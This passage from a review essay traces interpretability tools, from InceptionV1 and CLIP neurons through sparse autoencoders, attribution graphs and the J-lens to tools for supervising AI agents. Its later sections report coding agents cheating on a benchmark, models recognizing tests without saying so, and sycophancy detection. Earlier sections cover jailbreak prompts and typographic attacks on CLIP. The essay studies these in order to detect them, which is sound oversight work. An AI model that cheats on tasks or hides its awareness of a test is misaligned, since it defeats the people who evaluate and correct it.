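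Universality therefore holds for a minority of neurons, and the minority shrinks as models grow. The original claim defined features as directions, so this result doesn't fully settle it. Two networks could share a direction without sharing a neuron, and these methods would not detect it. The methods also compare activations, not weights, so a match doesn't show that two networks compute the feature in the same way.

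### Neurons for pictures and words

Goh's team made two claims about CLIP that later work mostly tested separately. The first was that some neurons respond to a subject whether it appears in a photo, a drawing or writing.

Other researchers have found similar neurons in other models. In 2022, Ghiasi and colleagues found CLIP features that respond to subjects such as death and music, even in images that don't look alike, according to *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024). *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found neurons that respond to images, neurons that respond to text, and neurons that respond to both, generally to the same concept in each.

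Multimodal neurons appeared even in a transformer trained only on text. In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues connected such a model to an image encoder with a single linear layer, leaving the transformer's weights unchanged, according to *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025). Neurons in the transformer's deeper layers turned visual information into related words, and experiments showed that these neurons affected the model's captions. These studies support the claim that multimodal neurons are a general phenomenon, but they don't recheck the labels of individual neurons in the original CLIP, such as the ones for Spider-Man and Donald Trump.

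The second claim was that a written word can override the object in a picture. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,162 photos of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. The models had to choose between the object and the word. For comparison, the team also tested them on the same photos with the writing covered in the note's color. Across 99 models similar to CLIP, the writing reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 98% to 37%.

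The size of the effect varies widely between models. One design scored between 68% and 92% on the photos with writing, depending on its training dataset. Among chatbots that accept images, GPT-4o lost less than 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4 about 8, while some smaller models lost more than 40.

Westerhoff and colleagues also tested several versions of LLaVA, a chatbot that uses one of OpenAI's CLIP models to process images. That CLIP model scored 34% by itself, but the largest LLaVA scored 85%. CLIP must therefore retain information about the object even when it answers incorrectly. It may also have retained information about the meerkat it labeled "iPod".

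It is less certain that multimodal neurons cause these mistakes. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) repeats a 2021 suggestion that they might. In *Dyslexify* (2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues found an earlier step in the process. They wrote a wrong label on each image and trained simple classifiers to identify either the object or the word from each layer's activations. Information about the object accumulated gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. Attention layers added the information about the word, and the layers that contain the neurons tended to make it harder for the classifiers to read.

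The team then looked for attention heads that focus on the part of an image containing text, and switched them off one at a time, as long as accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1 point. Disabling at most a tenth of the heads improved accuracy on mislabeled images by up to 22 points. In another experiment, Hufe and colleagues left the heads on and varied how much the heads attended to the image. The more they attended to it, the more effective the written words were.

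This is strong evidence that a small set of heads carries the words to CLIP's output. The experiments don't rule out that neurons combine word and object afterward. The comparison with Goh's work is also indirect, because that team studied a convolutional version of CLIP and Hufe's team studied transformers. Sparse autoencoders could help connect the two accounts. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) trained them on every layer of a CLIP transformer, so researchers can test features instead of single neurons.

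### Claims that still need a test

Gorton's analysis ended at layer 3b, so it offers no evidence about the dog-head detector in 4b (4b:409) or the car circuit in 4c. Bozoukov examined both layers in 2025, but only to test whether related features gather in the same branch. Someone could test the car circuit by removing the weights from the wheel detector and checking whether the car detector, 4c:447, still responds to cars but less to their wheels. For the dog-head detector, the obvious test is still the 3D model of a dog's head that Olah and his co-authors suggested.

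The universality of curve detectors is also less settled than their existence. The matching studies show that some features recur, but they don't trace a family of curve detectors and its weights through many networks, as the unpublished third article on curves was meant to do. Gandelsman's images support the idea that shared neurons cause predictable mistakes, but they don't test whether an activation atlas is a good way to find those mistakes.

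| Claim | Original evidence | Later test | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 contains a family of curve detectors | Photos, drawn arcs, weights and a handmade circuit | Gorton recovered them with SAEs and found missing orientations | Confirmed |
| Curve detectors form in vision networks generally | Examples from four networks | Matching studies found other shared features, without tracing this family | Plausible, but not systematically tested |
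| High-low frequency detectors help find boundaries | Photos, generated patterns and weights | Ding and colleagues found a similar structure in mice | Supported by a parallel in the brain |
| Superposition explains polysemantic neurons | A car feature spread over dog neurons | Toy networks, and examples of neurons that SAEs split | Demonstrated in toy networks, likely in real ones |
| Similar features form in different networks | Examples | Gurnee and colleagues matched 1% to 4% of neurons, and Dravid and colleagues 5% to 17% in small models | True of a minority of neurons, unsettled for directions |
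| Some neurons respond to a subject in both pictures and words | Photos, drawings and text shown to CLIP | Similar neurons in other models | Supported, though not for each original label |
| Writing can override the object in a picture | Handwritten labels | Westerhoff and colleagues measured an average loss of 26 points in 99 models | Confirmed, with large differences between models |
| Related features gather in the same branch of InceptionV1 | Analysis of single neurons | Bozoukov found examples in layers 4a to 4e with SAEs | Supported by examples |
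| 4b:409 detects dog heads, and 4c:447 combines wheels and windows into cars | Synthetic images, photos and weights | Outside the scope of Gorton's and Bozoukov's tests | Open |
| An atlas can reveal objects that cause mistakes | Patches that worked on about 40% of images | Gandelsman and colleagues predicted mistakes in CLIP without an atlas | Shared neurons do cause mistakes, but the atlas's own value is open |
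| Induction heads continue repeated text | Random tokens and removal of heads | Removal experiments in newer models | Confirmed, with a narrower role in large models |

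## 2023 to 2026: feature browsers and attribution graphs

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave researchers features to study in place of polysemantic neurons, but the features are unlabeled, and a large SAE has millions of them. Researchers therefore built feature browsers much like their earlier neuron browsers. They then built diagrams of how features influence one another.

### What a feature's page contains

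Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic set the pattern in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained SAEs on a small transformer with one layer of 512 neurons, concentrated on a version with 4,096 features, and published a page for each feature. Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin started in 2023, has similar pages for many public language models. Most of the displays have a counterpart in the older image tools:

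| Display | What the user sees | Earlier counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples | Passages that activate the feature most, with each token shaded by activation | Dataset examples |
| Activation histogram | How often each level of activation occurs, often with passages from several levels | The photos sorted by activation for a curve detector |
| Affected outputs | The tokens whose logits the feature raises or lowers most | Attribution from a channel to classes |
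| Automatic label | A short description written by a language model | Names that researchers chose by hand |

There is no synthetic image, since feature visualization is hard to apply to text.

The list of affected outputs is computed from the weights. Each token k in the vocabulary has a vector uₖ that the model uses to compute the token's logit. A feature with direction d and activation f therefore adds about f × (d·uₖ) to that logit. The calculation ignores the layers between the feature and the output, so we learn little from it about a feature near the start of a deep model.

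A Neuronpedia user can search feature labels, or type a sentence and see which features respond to each word. The user can also open a feature to see its examples and enter new text to test its label. For example, someone who suspects that a "legal contracts" feature responds to any formal prose can test it on a wedding invitation.

Bricken's team tested a few features thoroughly. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens that activated one of these features, although the feature's weaker activations were less specific. One researcher also rated features and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so he couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

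Pages for larger models are often less clear. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind said in 2025 that the Neuronpedia features that activate on an arbitrary sentence don't seem to match a crisp explanation, and that weak activations often make no sense.

### How well the labels predict activations

Nobody can read millions of pages, so a language model writes the labels. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual method in 2023, and Smith and colleagues describe a recent version of it:

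1. A language model reads a feature's top examples, examples from each part of its activation range, and some passages that don't activate it. It then writes a description.
2. The model gets the description and a set of new passages, and estimates how strongly each one activates the feature.
3. The label's score is the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the true activations.

This procedure avoids the worst mistake of the BERT study, in which people named neurons from ten top sentences. It also tests each label, and many fail. Bills's team had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model, and only about 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or more. Huang and colleagues (2023) then tested the method's highest-confidence explanations. They found high error rates and little or no evidence that the neurons affected the model's behavior as the explanations implied.

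SAE features tend to score better than neurons, but an average over features can hide a poorly labeled feature that fires often. Suppose 99 features each fire on one token in 10,000 and have labels that score 0.9, while one feature fires on half of all tokens and has a label that scores 0. The plain average is 0.89. Weighting each score by how often the feature fires gives an average of about 0.02, which is closer to what someone sees when they type in a sentence and look at which features fire. Smith's team recommended reporting both numbers. They had found that common kinds of SAE contain features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens and often have no clear meaning. Adding a penalty during training removed most of these features but slightly reduced accuracy.

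A label can also describe its feature correctly but give the wrong idea of what the model represents. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, examines concepts that lie along a curve in activation space, such as temperature in Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE feature labeled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the curve, and a feature for extreme heat fires at the other. A reader who opens either feature's page sees only part of the curve and has no reason to suspect that the rest exists. Goodfire groups features that tend to fire in related patterns and studies each group together.

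### A network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a control, on copies of the same models with random weights. A random copy has learned nothing about language, so any "concept" on one of its feature pages can't have come from the model's training. In many settings, the automatic labels for features from the random copies scored about as well as those for features from the trained models.

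A random network still passes along information about which token it received, and the tokens have plenty of structure. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "river" in such a network, and a language model can label it correctly. Heap's team also measured how many different tokens each feature responds to, as a rough guide to how abstract it is, and found that trained and random models differed on this measure.

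The control therefore shows that a good label score is poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned, much as the clear patterns in random BERT directions were poor evidence about neurons. It doesn't show that SAE features are meaningless. An intervention test is harder to pass by accident, because a random network has no sensible behavior to change.

### Google DeepMind tries to use the features

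In 2024, scaling SAEs to larger models was one of the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The following year, the team asked whether SAEs were useful for tasks people already wanted to do. Smith and colleagues chose to test this by detecting prompts from users who want help with something harmful.

The simplest competitor was a linear probe, a classifier that needs no SAE. It computes w·h + b from an activation vector h, with weights learned from labeled examples. The SAE version could use only a few features. The team expected this to help, because a detector built from a few real concepts should not depend on accidental quirks of the training examples and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

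The team trained both of them on 4,046 prompts for Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some test prompts contained jailbreaks, wording meant to get around a model's refusals, of kinds that weren't in the training set. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to put an offensive sentence into capitals. The team measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

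The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples well. About 20 features together fit them well but did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the reverse of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half the gap. The team also trained a probe on the SAE's approximations of the activation vectors. Its AUROC on unfamiliar prompts was 0.048 lower than that of a probe trained on the original vectors, because the approximations had lost some of the information the probe needed.

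The SAE did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. While looking for features that separated the two kinds of prompt, the researchers found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have done well by checking the punctuation. The researchers fixed the data before running the comparison, so the SAE contributed to the probe's excellent score.

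Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also find such flaws. According to Smith's team, one of these methods was to list the passages that most strongly activate a linear probe. This method uses the dataset-example display again, but for a direction that somebody chose for a purpose.

Defenders of SAEs reasonably answered that a probe can only look for something a person has already thought of and labeled, whereas an SAE might find a feature nobody expected. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* grants that the negative results are "not very important" for someone interested only in this kind of discovery. It also includes the objection that testing every concept at the same layer is unfair, because the model may represent some concepts more cleanly at other layers. Smith's team added that "harmful intent"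 may be a fuzzy human category for which the model has no single feature.

The team still decided to give SAE research a lower priority. It worried that SAEs had so rarely clearly beaten simple competing methods, though it didn't consider any one failure decisive. This seems right. If a browser's main use is to suggest ideas, it should be judged by how many good ideas people get from it that they wouldn't have had otherwise, and hardly anyone has measured that.

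### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

A feature page describes one feature in isolation. In 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how features combine to produce an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explained it in *Circuit Tracing*, and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could reach this answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have simply learned that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

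The difficulty is that features pass through the model's MLP layers, which are nonlinear and full of polysemantic neurons. As Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain, the method replaces these layers with a more readable substitute called a transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts what a layer will output instead of copying the layer's activations. To build the graph, the researchers:

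1. Trained a transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to the outputs of several later layers.
2. Ran the prompt and recorded the active features. At each layer and token, they added an error term for whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the substitute gave exactly the same answer as the real model.
3. Froze the attention weights at the values they had for this prompt. Each feature's input is then just a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.
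4. Drew an arrow for each contribution, removed features and arrows with little influence on the answer, and grouped similar features by hand.

An arrow's strength is the first feature's activation times the weight connecting it to the second. This kind of calculation was only an approximation for InceptionV1's class scores. It is exact for the frozen substitute, but not for the original model.

In the finished graph, features for "Dallas" lead to features for "Texas", and features for "capital" lead to a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both paths meet at features that promote "Austin". A weaker arrow goes directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to work out the answer through "Texas" and use a direct shortcut at the same time.

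If the "Texas" features carry the intermediate step, as the graph indicates, replacing them with "California" features from another prompt should change the real model's answer to "Sacramento". When the researchers did this, the model answered "Sacramento". With features for Georgia, it answered "Atlanta". This is more specific evidence than the activation atlas's baseball test, because the change was inside the model and the graph predicted the exact word.

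The graphs leave out a lot. Pruning typically removed nine tenths of the features, along with about a fifth of the behavior that the full graph explained. Because the method freezes attention, the graph doesn't show why a head attended to "Dallas." The error terms have arrows in the graph but no interpretation, and without them the substitute chose the same next token as the original model only about half the time. The researchers also said that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published graphs are the successful cases. Each graph covers only one prompt, so another prompt about a state capital needs a new graph and new decisions about which features to group.

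Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs in May 2025, and Neuronpedia hosts the graphs. The software produces a similar Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. People outside Anthropic can inspect and edit the steps in that graph, but they can't examine the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same way.

### Words the model doesn't write

Anthropic's researchers later tested hidden steps like "Texas" with a method that needs no SAE or transcoder. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), describes the method, which identifies the words that an activation vector would, on average, make the model more likely to say, either now or later.

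Let h be the vector for one token at some layer. A small change to h changes the vectors at the end of the model, both for that token and for later ones. The matrix J records the average size of these effects over many positions in 1,000 prompts. The readout is

softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where norm rescales the vector and W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final vectors into logits. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats a vector in the middle of the model as if it were already at the end. That works reasonably well in late layers and poorly in early ones.

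The interactive display is a table with a cell for each combination of layer and prompt token, showing the top word for each. Clicking a cell opens the full list, and users can pin words to follow their rank through the model. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. As it counted, the display showed "halfway" and "done". It also showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", which were not in the answer and mostly not in the prompt.

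The team tested these readouts by intervening on them. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers contained "spider". The team measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the vector contained, then swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. For example, a vector with 3 of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

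Across 50 prompts of this type, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the predicted answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. A harder test used the same swap for many questions. For example, replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question, including some about months, animals and numbers, this worked in 76 of 192 attempts, and in 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

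Some of these swaps may have worked because the vector for "France" already contains some of "Paris", so the swap changed the answer directly, without an intermediate step. Gurnee's team checked this by swapping either the intermediate word or the answer at different depths. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, as it should if the model uses "France" to find "Paris".

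One experiment shows that users can't assume a word in the readout affects the model's output. The team gave the model passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or an author who wrote in it. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Only the swap distinguished these cases, since "Spanish" appeared in the readout in both.

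The J-lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model. The words it finds account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations at any layer. When the model had to break a line at the right place, the readout contained no numbers, although the model was clearly tracking the line's length.

### A second laboratory tries it

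Anthropic gave an early draft to several outside experts and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Most of the commentary is about whether the findings resemble theories of human consciousness, which is irrelevant to whether the display can be trusted. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team and co-wrote its negative report on SAEs, repeated some of the experiments with two younger researchers on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

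The results were mixed. Swapping words weakly affected what the model said it was thinking of. Experiments on translation and misspelled words worked. The swaps also changed answers to two-step factual questions, but swapping the answer itself always worked better, so the Qwen results don't rule out the less interesting explanation. Nanda suspected his questions were too easy. The experiments on arithmetic and on planning rhymes failed, which he thought could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model.

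*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reported that Claude picks a rhyming word before it writes the line that leads up to it. Gurnee's team found the same with the J-lens. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the end of a couplet from "coming fight" to "morning light". Both methods support the finding, but both come from the company that makes Claude.

Nanda was nevertheless convinced that models keep intermediate results in a form the J-lens can partly read. His group also found, by chance, that when Qwen processed an ambiguous sentence, such as a pun or a line of verse without context, Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the readout. Suppressing them made the model less likely to identify the pun. He called this result preliminary because suppressing any direction can damage a model in ways unrelated to the direction's meaning.

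He expects the J-lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them, with many false positives. Geirhos and colleagues had recommended almost the same thing for synthetic images, in nearly the same words. But the J-lens is much easier to check, because ten prompts give nearly as good a lens as 1,000, and a coding agent reproduced most of the method from the paper. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* also works through a small example on an open model.

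A tool that runs a compressed copy of a model can misrepresent the original. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) is a browser tool that applies the logit lens to a model at many points in its training. Users can watch "Tokyo" become the top completion for "The capital of Japan is the city of", lose its place for a long stretch, and recover. The team compared the displayed words with those from the full-precision model. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers, a common way to make models fit in a browser, changed almost half of the top words in the last layer, while 16-bit storage changed none. A check like this would have caught the faulty copy of InceptionV1 much sooner. Okada and colleagues point out that even an accurate display can mislead, since predictions read from the middle of a model can be brittle.

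### Language models that read weights

In November 2026, it began to look as if people might not need any of these displays. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small networks that had learned to play simple video games. Without running any code, Astra correctly identified the game played by a network of 17,253 weights as Breakout, with a stated confidence of 99%. It also identified the other three games correctly.

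The next day, Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that a much smaller model could do the same for Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man. Each of these took 46 to 65 minutes, and he was still waiting for its answer on the fourth game, Freeway. He found the model's reasoning "almost incomprehensible".

*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) replied with heatmaps of the networks' weights. The networks receive the game as a grid, and their inputs have labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". With three lines of code, Goedecke computed the overall size of the weights attached to each square and plotted the result. In Breakout, the "agent" squares with large weights form a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. In Pac-Man, the maze is visible. He thought anyone could name at least three of the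 games from the heatmaps, although a commenter disagreed. For these networks, a simple display may let a person see at a glance what took a laptop model most of an hour.

In the headline result, Astra worked on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model that often gets stuck repeating itself. Astra reduced the repetition by editing 0.016% of the model's weights, which raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In this experiment Astra could run code and test the model. According to Goedecke, it compared texts that looped with texts that didn't, measured which weights contributed to the difference, and reduced those weights, as a competent researcher would. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) ranks this result among the best supported of the eight experiments. The share of answers that ran on until they hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%, which supports Astra's diagnosis. Astra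 could barely improve a different small model that rarely loops.

Two of the other experiments are more informative about discovery. Astra used a method published by human researchers to look for attention heads that copy earlier text in three small language models, and it found exactly the ones that direct measurements had identified. It also tried to tell which of two models was sycophantic, meaning inclined to agree with the user regardless of the facts. It failed all four times when it had only the weights, but it was right all three times once it could look at attention patterns on texts of its choice, a result that would happen by luck one time in eight.

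A person no longer has to inspect the network, at least for small networks and for mechanisms that researchers already know how to find. The measurements that people's tools provide still seem necessary. Astra did better at the subtle task when it had the same attention maps that BertViz draws, and Nanda suggested giving a language model the top ten J-lens words for every position instead of having a person read the table. None of these experiments involved reading the weights of a large model.

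*Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability* proposes going further by training models specifically to answer questions about other models' activations and weights. Their answers would be longer automatic labels and would need the same checks, starting with whether they are just as fluent when the network is random. People will want displays for these checks, because somebody has to be able to dispute the model's interpretation, and an hour of incomprehensible reasoning gives them little basis for doing so.

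### Better tests, fewer lasting features

This generation of tools has clearly done better than earlier ones on the first two of the four tests of durability. Researchers score its labels on new text, and its best claims specify the word that should appear after an intervention. Researchers also ran the random-network control and the comparison with linear probes within two years of *Towards Monosemanticity*, whereas synthetic images had been in use for more than a decade before anyone ran comparable experiments on them.

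The record on reproduction is more mixed. Methods spread within weeks, and outsiders can now rerun them on open models, but many of the most striking findings are about Claude, whose weights are private. Anyone can still download InceptionV1 and test unit 4b:409, whereas a reader who doubts a "Texas" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku has to look for something similar in another model. If it isn't there, as with the rhymes in Qwen, it's hard to know whether the original claim was wrong or just doesn't apply to that other model.

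The main weakness of these findings is that few later results would have to change if a given feature's label turned out to be wrong. Gorton could return to the same ten curve detectors four years later because they are neurons, which are fixed parts of the trained network. An SAE feature exists only relative to a particular SAE, and training another SAE with different settings can split the feature or merge it with another. The claim most likely to last is that a language model answering a two-step question often works out the middle step without writing it down, and that changing this step can change the answer. This claim isn't about any particular feature. Results from both transcoders and the J-lens support it in Claude, but the evidence from Qwen is still ambiguous.

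## 2025 to 2026: interfaces for supervising AI systems

A person who supervises an AI agent needs to find out what the agent did and whether anything went wrong. They rarely need to know how the model represents a particular concept, such as Texas. Their main evidence is the transcript, which records the instructions the agent received, its messages, its tool calls and their results.

Transcripts of AI agents' work are too long for people to read in bulk. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes tests that produce thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. The institute usually reports the share of tasks an agent completed, but warns that this number alone can hide important differences. Transluce, an AI research organization, notes that a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Language models therefore do most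 of the reading, and people look at the models' summaries, scores and categories.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a tool in which several reviewer models read each transcript, along with its original score and information about the intended solution. They return their own scores, each with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI then combines the reviewers' answers. In one set of results, it counted only detections with an average confidence of at least 5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* similarly searches transcripts for refusals, faulty test environments and signs that a model has recognized a test. Users can compare its results with human-labeled examples.

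Other displays read the model's activations. They include the SAE features familiar from feature browsers and two newer methods that produce sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation vector in free text. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out that Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for things that may be missing from a transcript, such as a model recognizing a test without saying so. In these cases nobody knows the right answer, so it is hard to tell how far to trust the tools.

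### Searching 200 runs for cheating

Transluce's tool, Docent, lets users ask questions about a whole collection of transcripts. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) demonstrates it by looking for cheating on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of real programming tasks:

1. The user asks a coding assistant to score the runs for possible cheating. The assistant writes a short script, which Docent displays as a plan.
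2. A "query step" selects 200 runs that the benchmark counted as successful. This is an ordinary database query and involves no language model.
3. A "reading step" gives each run to GPT-5.5 with a prompt that defines suspicious behavior.
4. Before GPT-5.5 reads anything, the user can inspect the query and the prompt, and then approve the step or ask for changes.
5. The results appear in a table. GPT-5.5's claims come with citations, so the user can open the passage behind each one.

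A user with a broader question can add more steps. In an example from the tool's documentation, Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a model briefly summarizes the mistakes in each of 100 transcripts. A second query collects the summaries, and another model sorts them into five to ten categories.

Transluce found cases of cheating in about 15 minutes. It designed the plans because coding assistants can misread data or pick examples that support a misleading conclusion, and users can't tell from the final answer that this has happened. A plan records the choices behind the answer, such as which runs the model read and what it was looking for. If users turn on automatic approval, however, nobody has to check those choices before the model starts reading.

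Citations also don't show what the model missed. If GPT-5.5 cites a line where an agent copied a solution, the user can confirm it in seconds, but finding out how many cheats GPT-5.5 overlooked means reading some of the runs it cleared. The documentation also warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts will probably report a difference even if there isn't a real one. Transluce recommends using such comparisons to propose hypotheses, not to confirm them, as researchers had advised for synthetic images and the J-lens.

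Evidence from outside Docent's interface supports some of the findings made with it. *Introducing Docent*, Transluce's 2025 announcement, describes agents that tried to use software packages missing from their test environment. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate on the benchmark from 68.6% to 78%. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page summarizes another case, in which GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on a benchmark called Terminal-Bench. Docent's users traced the drop to time-outs, which ended 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's and can be counted without Docent. But Transluce chose these successes, and they don't show whether people reach better conclusions with Docent than by spending the same time on a random sample of transcripts.

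### Data scientists who trusted the charts too much

Earlier experiments on simpler models are a reason to ask for that comparison. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use popular interpretability tools on a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

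Six participants used charts of how each input affected the prediction, and five used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. Ten realized that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, but only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three different names.

The team then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced visualizations. Participants leaned toward deploying the model despite noticing suspicious things about it. They did so even when the researchers gave them manipulated charts that made no sense, although experienced data scientists were less prone to this.

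All 11 people in the first part had a tool, so their mistakes don't show how they would have done without one. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 119 machine learning practitioners that included a group without interpretability tools. People with static charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as the group without tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate.

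The researchers think this happens because people stop at the first answer that seems good enough. In their example, a model predicts that a 37-year-old passenger survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, and the question is which change would reverse the prediction. A chart shows that older passengers were less likely to survive, so someone might settle on changing the age to 70. That isn't enough for this passenger, who was traveling in first class, but lowering the fare from $52.55 to $10 is.

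Kaur's team had hoped that interactive tools would make people think harder. But two further groups, who used interactive tools from Microsoft and Google, also settled for inaccurate answers, and they reported more effort and lower usability. In an exploratory analysis, accurate answers tended to go with lower confidence and more skepticism, so a supervision tool that makes its users feel confident may be doing harm.

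### What users liked and what they got right

Two 2026 studies tested displays of language models' internals on people who weren't interpretability researchers. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) tested a web application with 18 computer science students. One page showed a heatmap of influential words, another placed the prompt on a map of different kinds of task, and a third showed a circuit graph of the kind Anthropic introduced. A second language model explained each picture in words.

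The students rated the task map and the circuit page significantly higher than the heatmap. Eidt and Feldhus report that students clearly preferred interactive displays, but the three pages presented different analyses, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of interactivity. Students also found the main circuit graph overwhelming.

On nine multiple-choice questions, novices scored 95%, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The researchers suggest that the explanations helped novices catch up, since experience had no statistically significant relationship with the score. It is also possible that the questions were easy. Scores this high can't be used to tell a good display from a bad one, and the study had no group that answered without the explanations.

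The application also checked the written explanations against the data behind the graphs and confirmed between 87% and 100% of the claims, depending on the display. It compared numerical claims directly with the data. For claims such as "Early layers handle syntax", it relied on the model that had written the explanation to judge whether they were plausible. The check can catch errors in how an explanation describes a graph, but it can't detect whether the graph misrepresents the model being studied.

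*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a website where users can intervene on a model's activations. The site shows a grid of words decoded with the logit lens from each layer at each position in a prompt. Users can drag a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's, which copies the activations at that point. For example, copying a cell from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into "The Colosseum is in the city of" can change the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

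The team assigned 61 people without a background in AI to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, a popular website that teaches how a language model is built. All 61 participants then took the same test.

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
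| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

The difference in test scores was inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, which is consistent with a substantial disadvantage but at most a small benefit. One question used the term "weights", which only the other website taught, and excluding it reduced the gap from 1.22 to 0.91 correct answers.

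PatchLens users found the task less demanding and explored much more. They rated their understanding about as highly as the other group did, but answered 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for the other group. Their ratings exceeded their accuracy on six of the nine topics, compared with one of nine for the other group. Lincroft and colleagues compare this with the overconfidence that Kaur's team found in 2020, though they didn't test the differences for individual topics statistically.

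Neither study tested whether people could catch a model doing something wrong. They are mainly useful as a warning to designers that measures of satisfaction, effort and perceived understanding can look good while accuracy stays the same or falls.

### Looking for a planted objective

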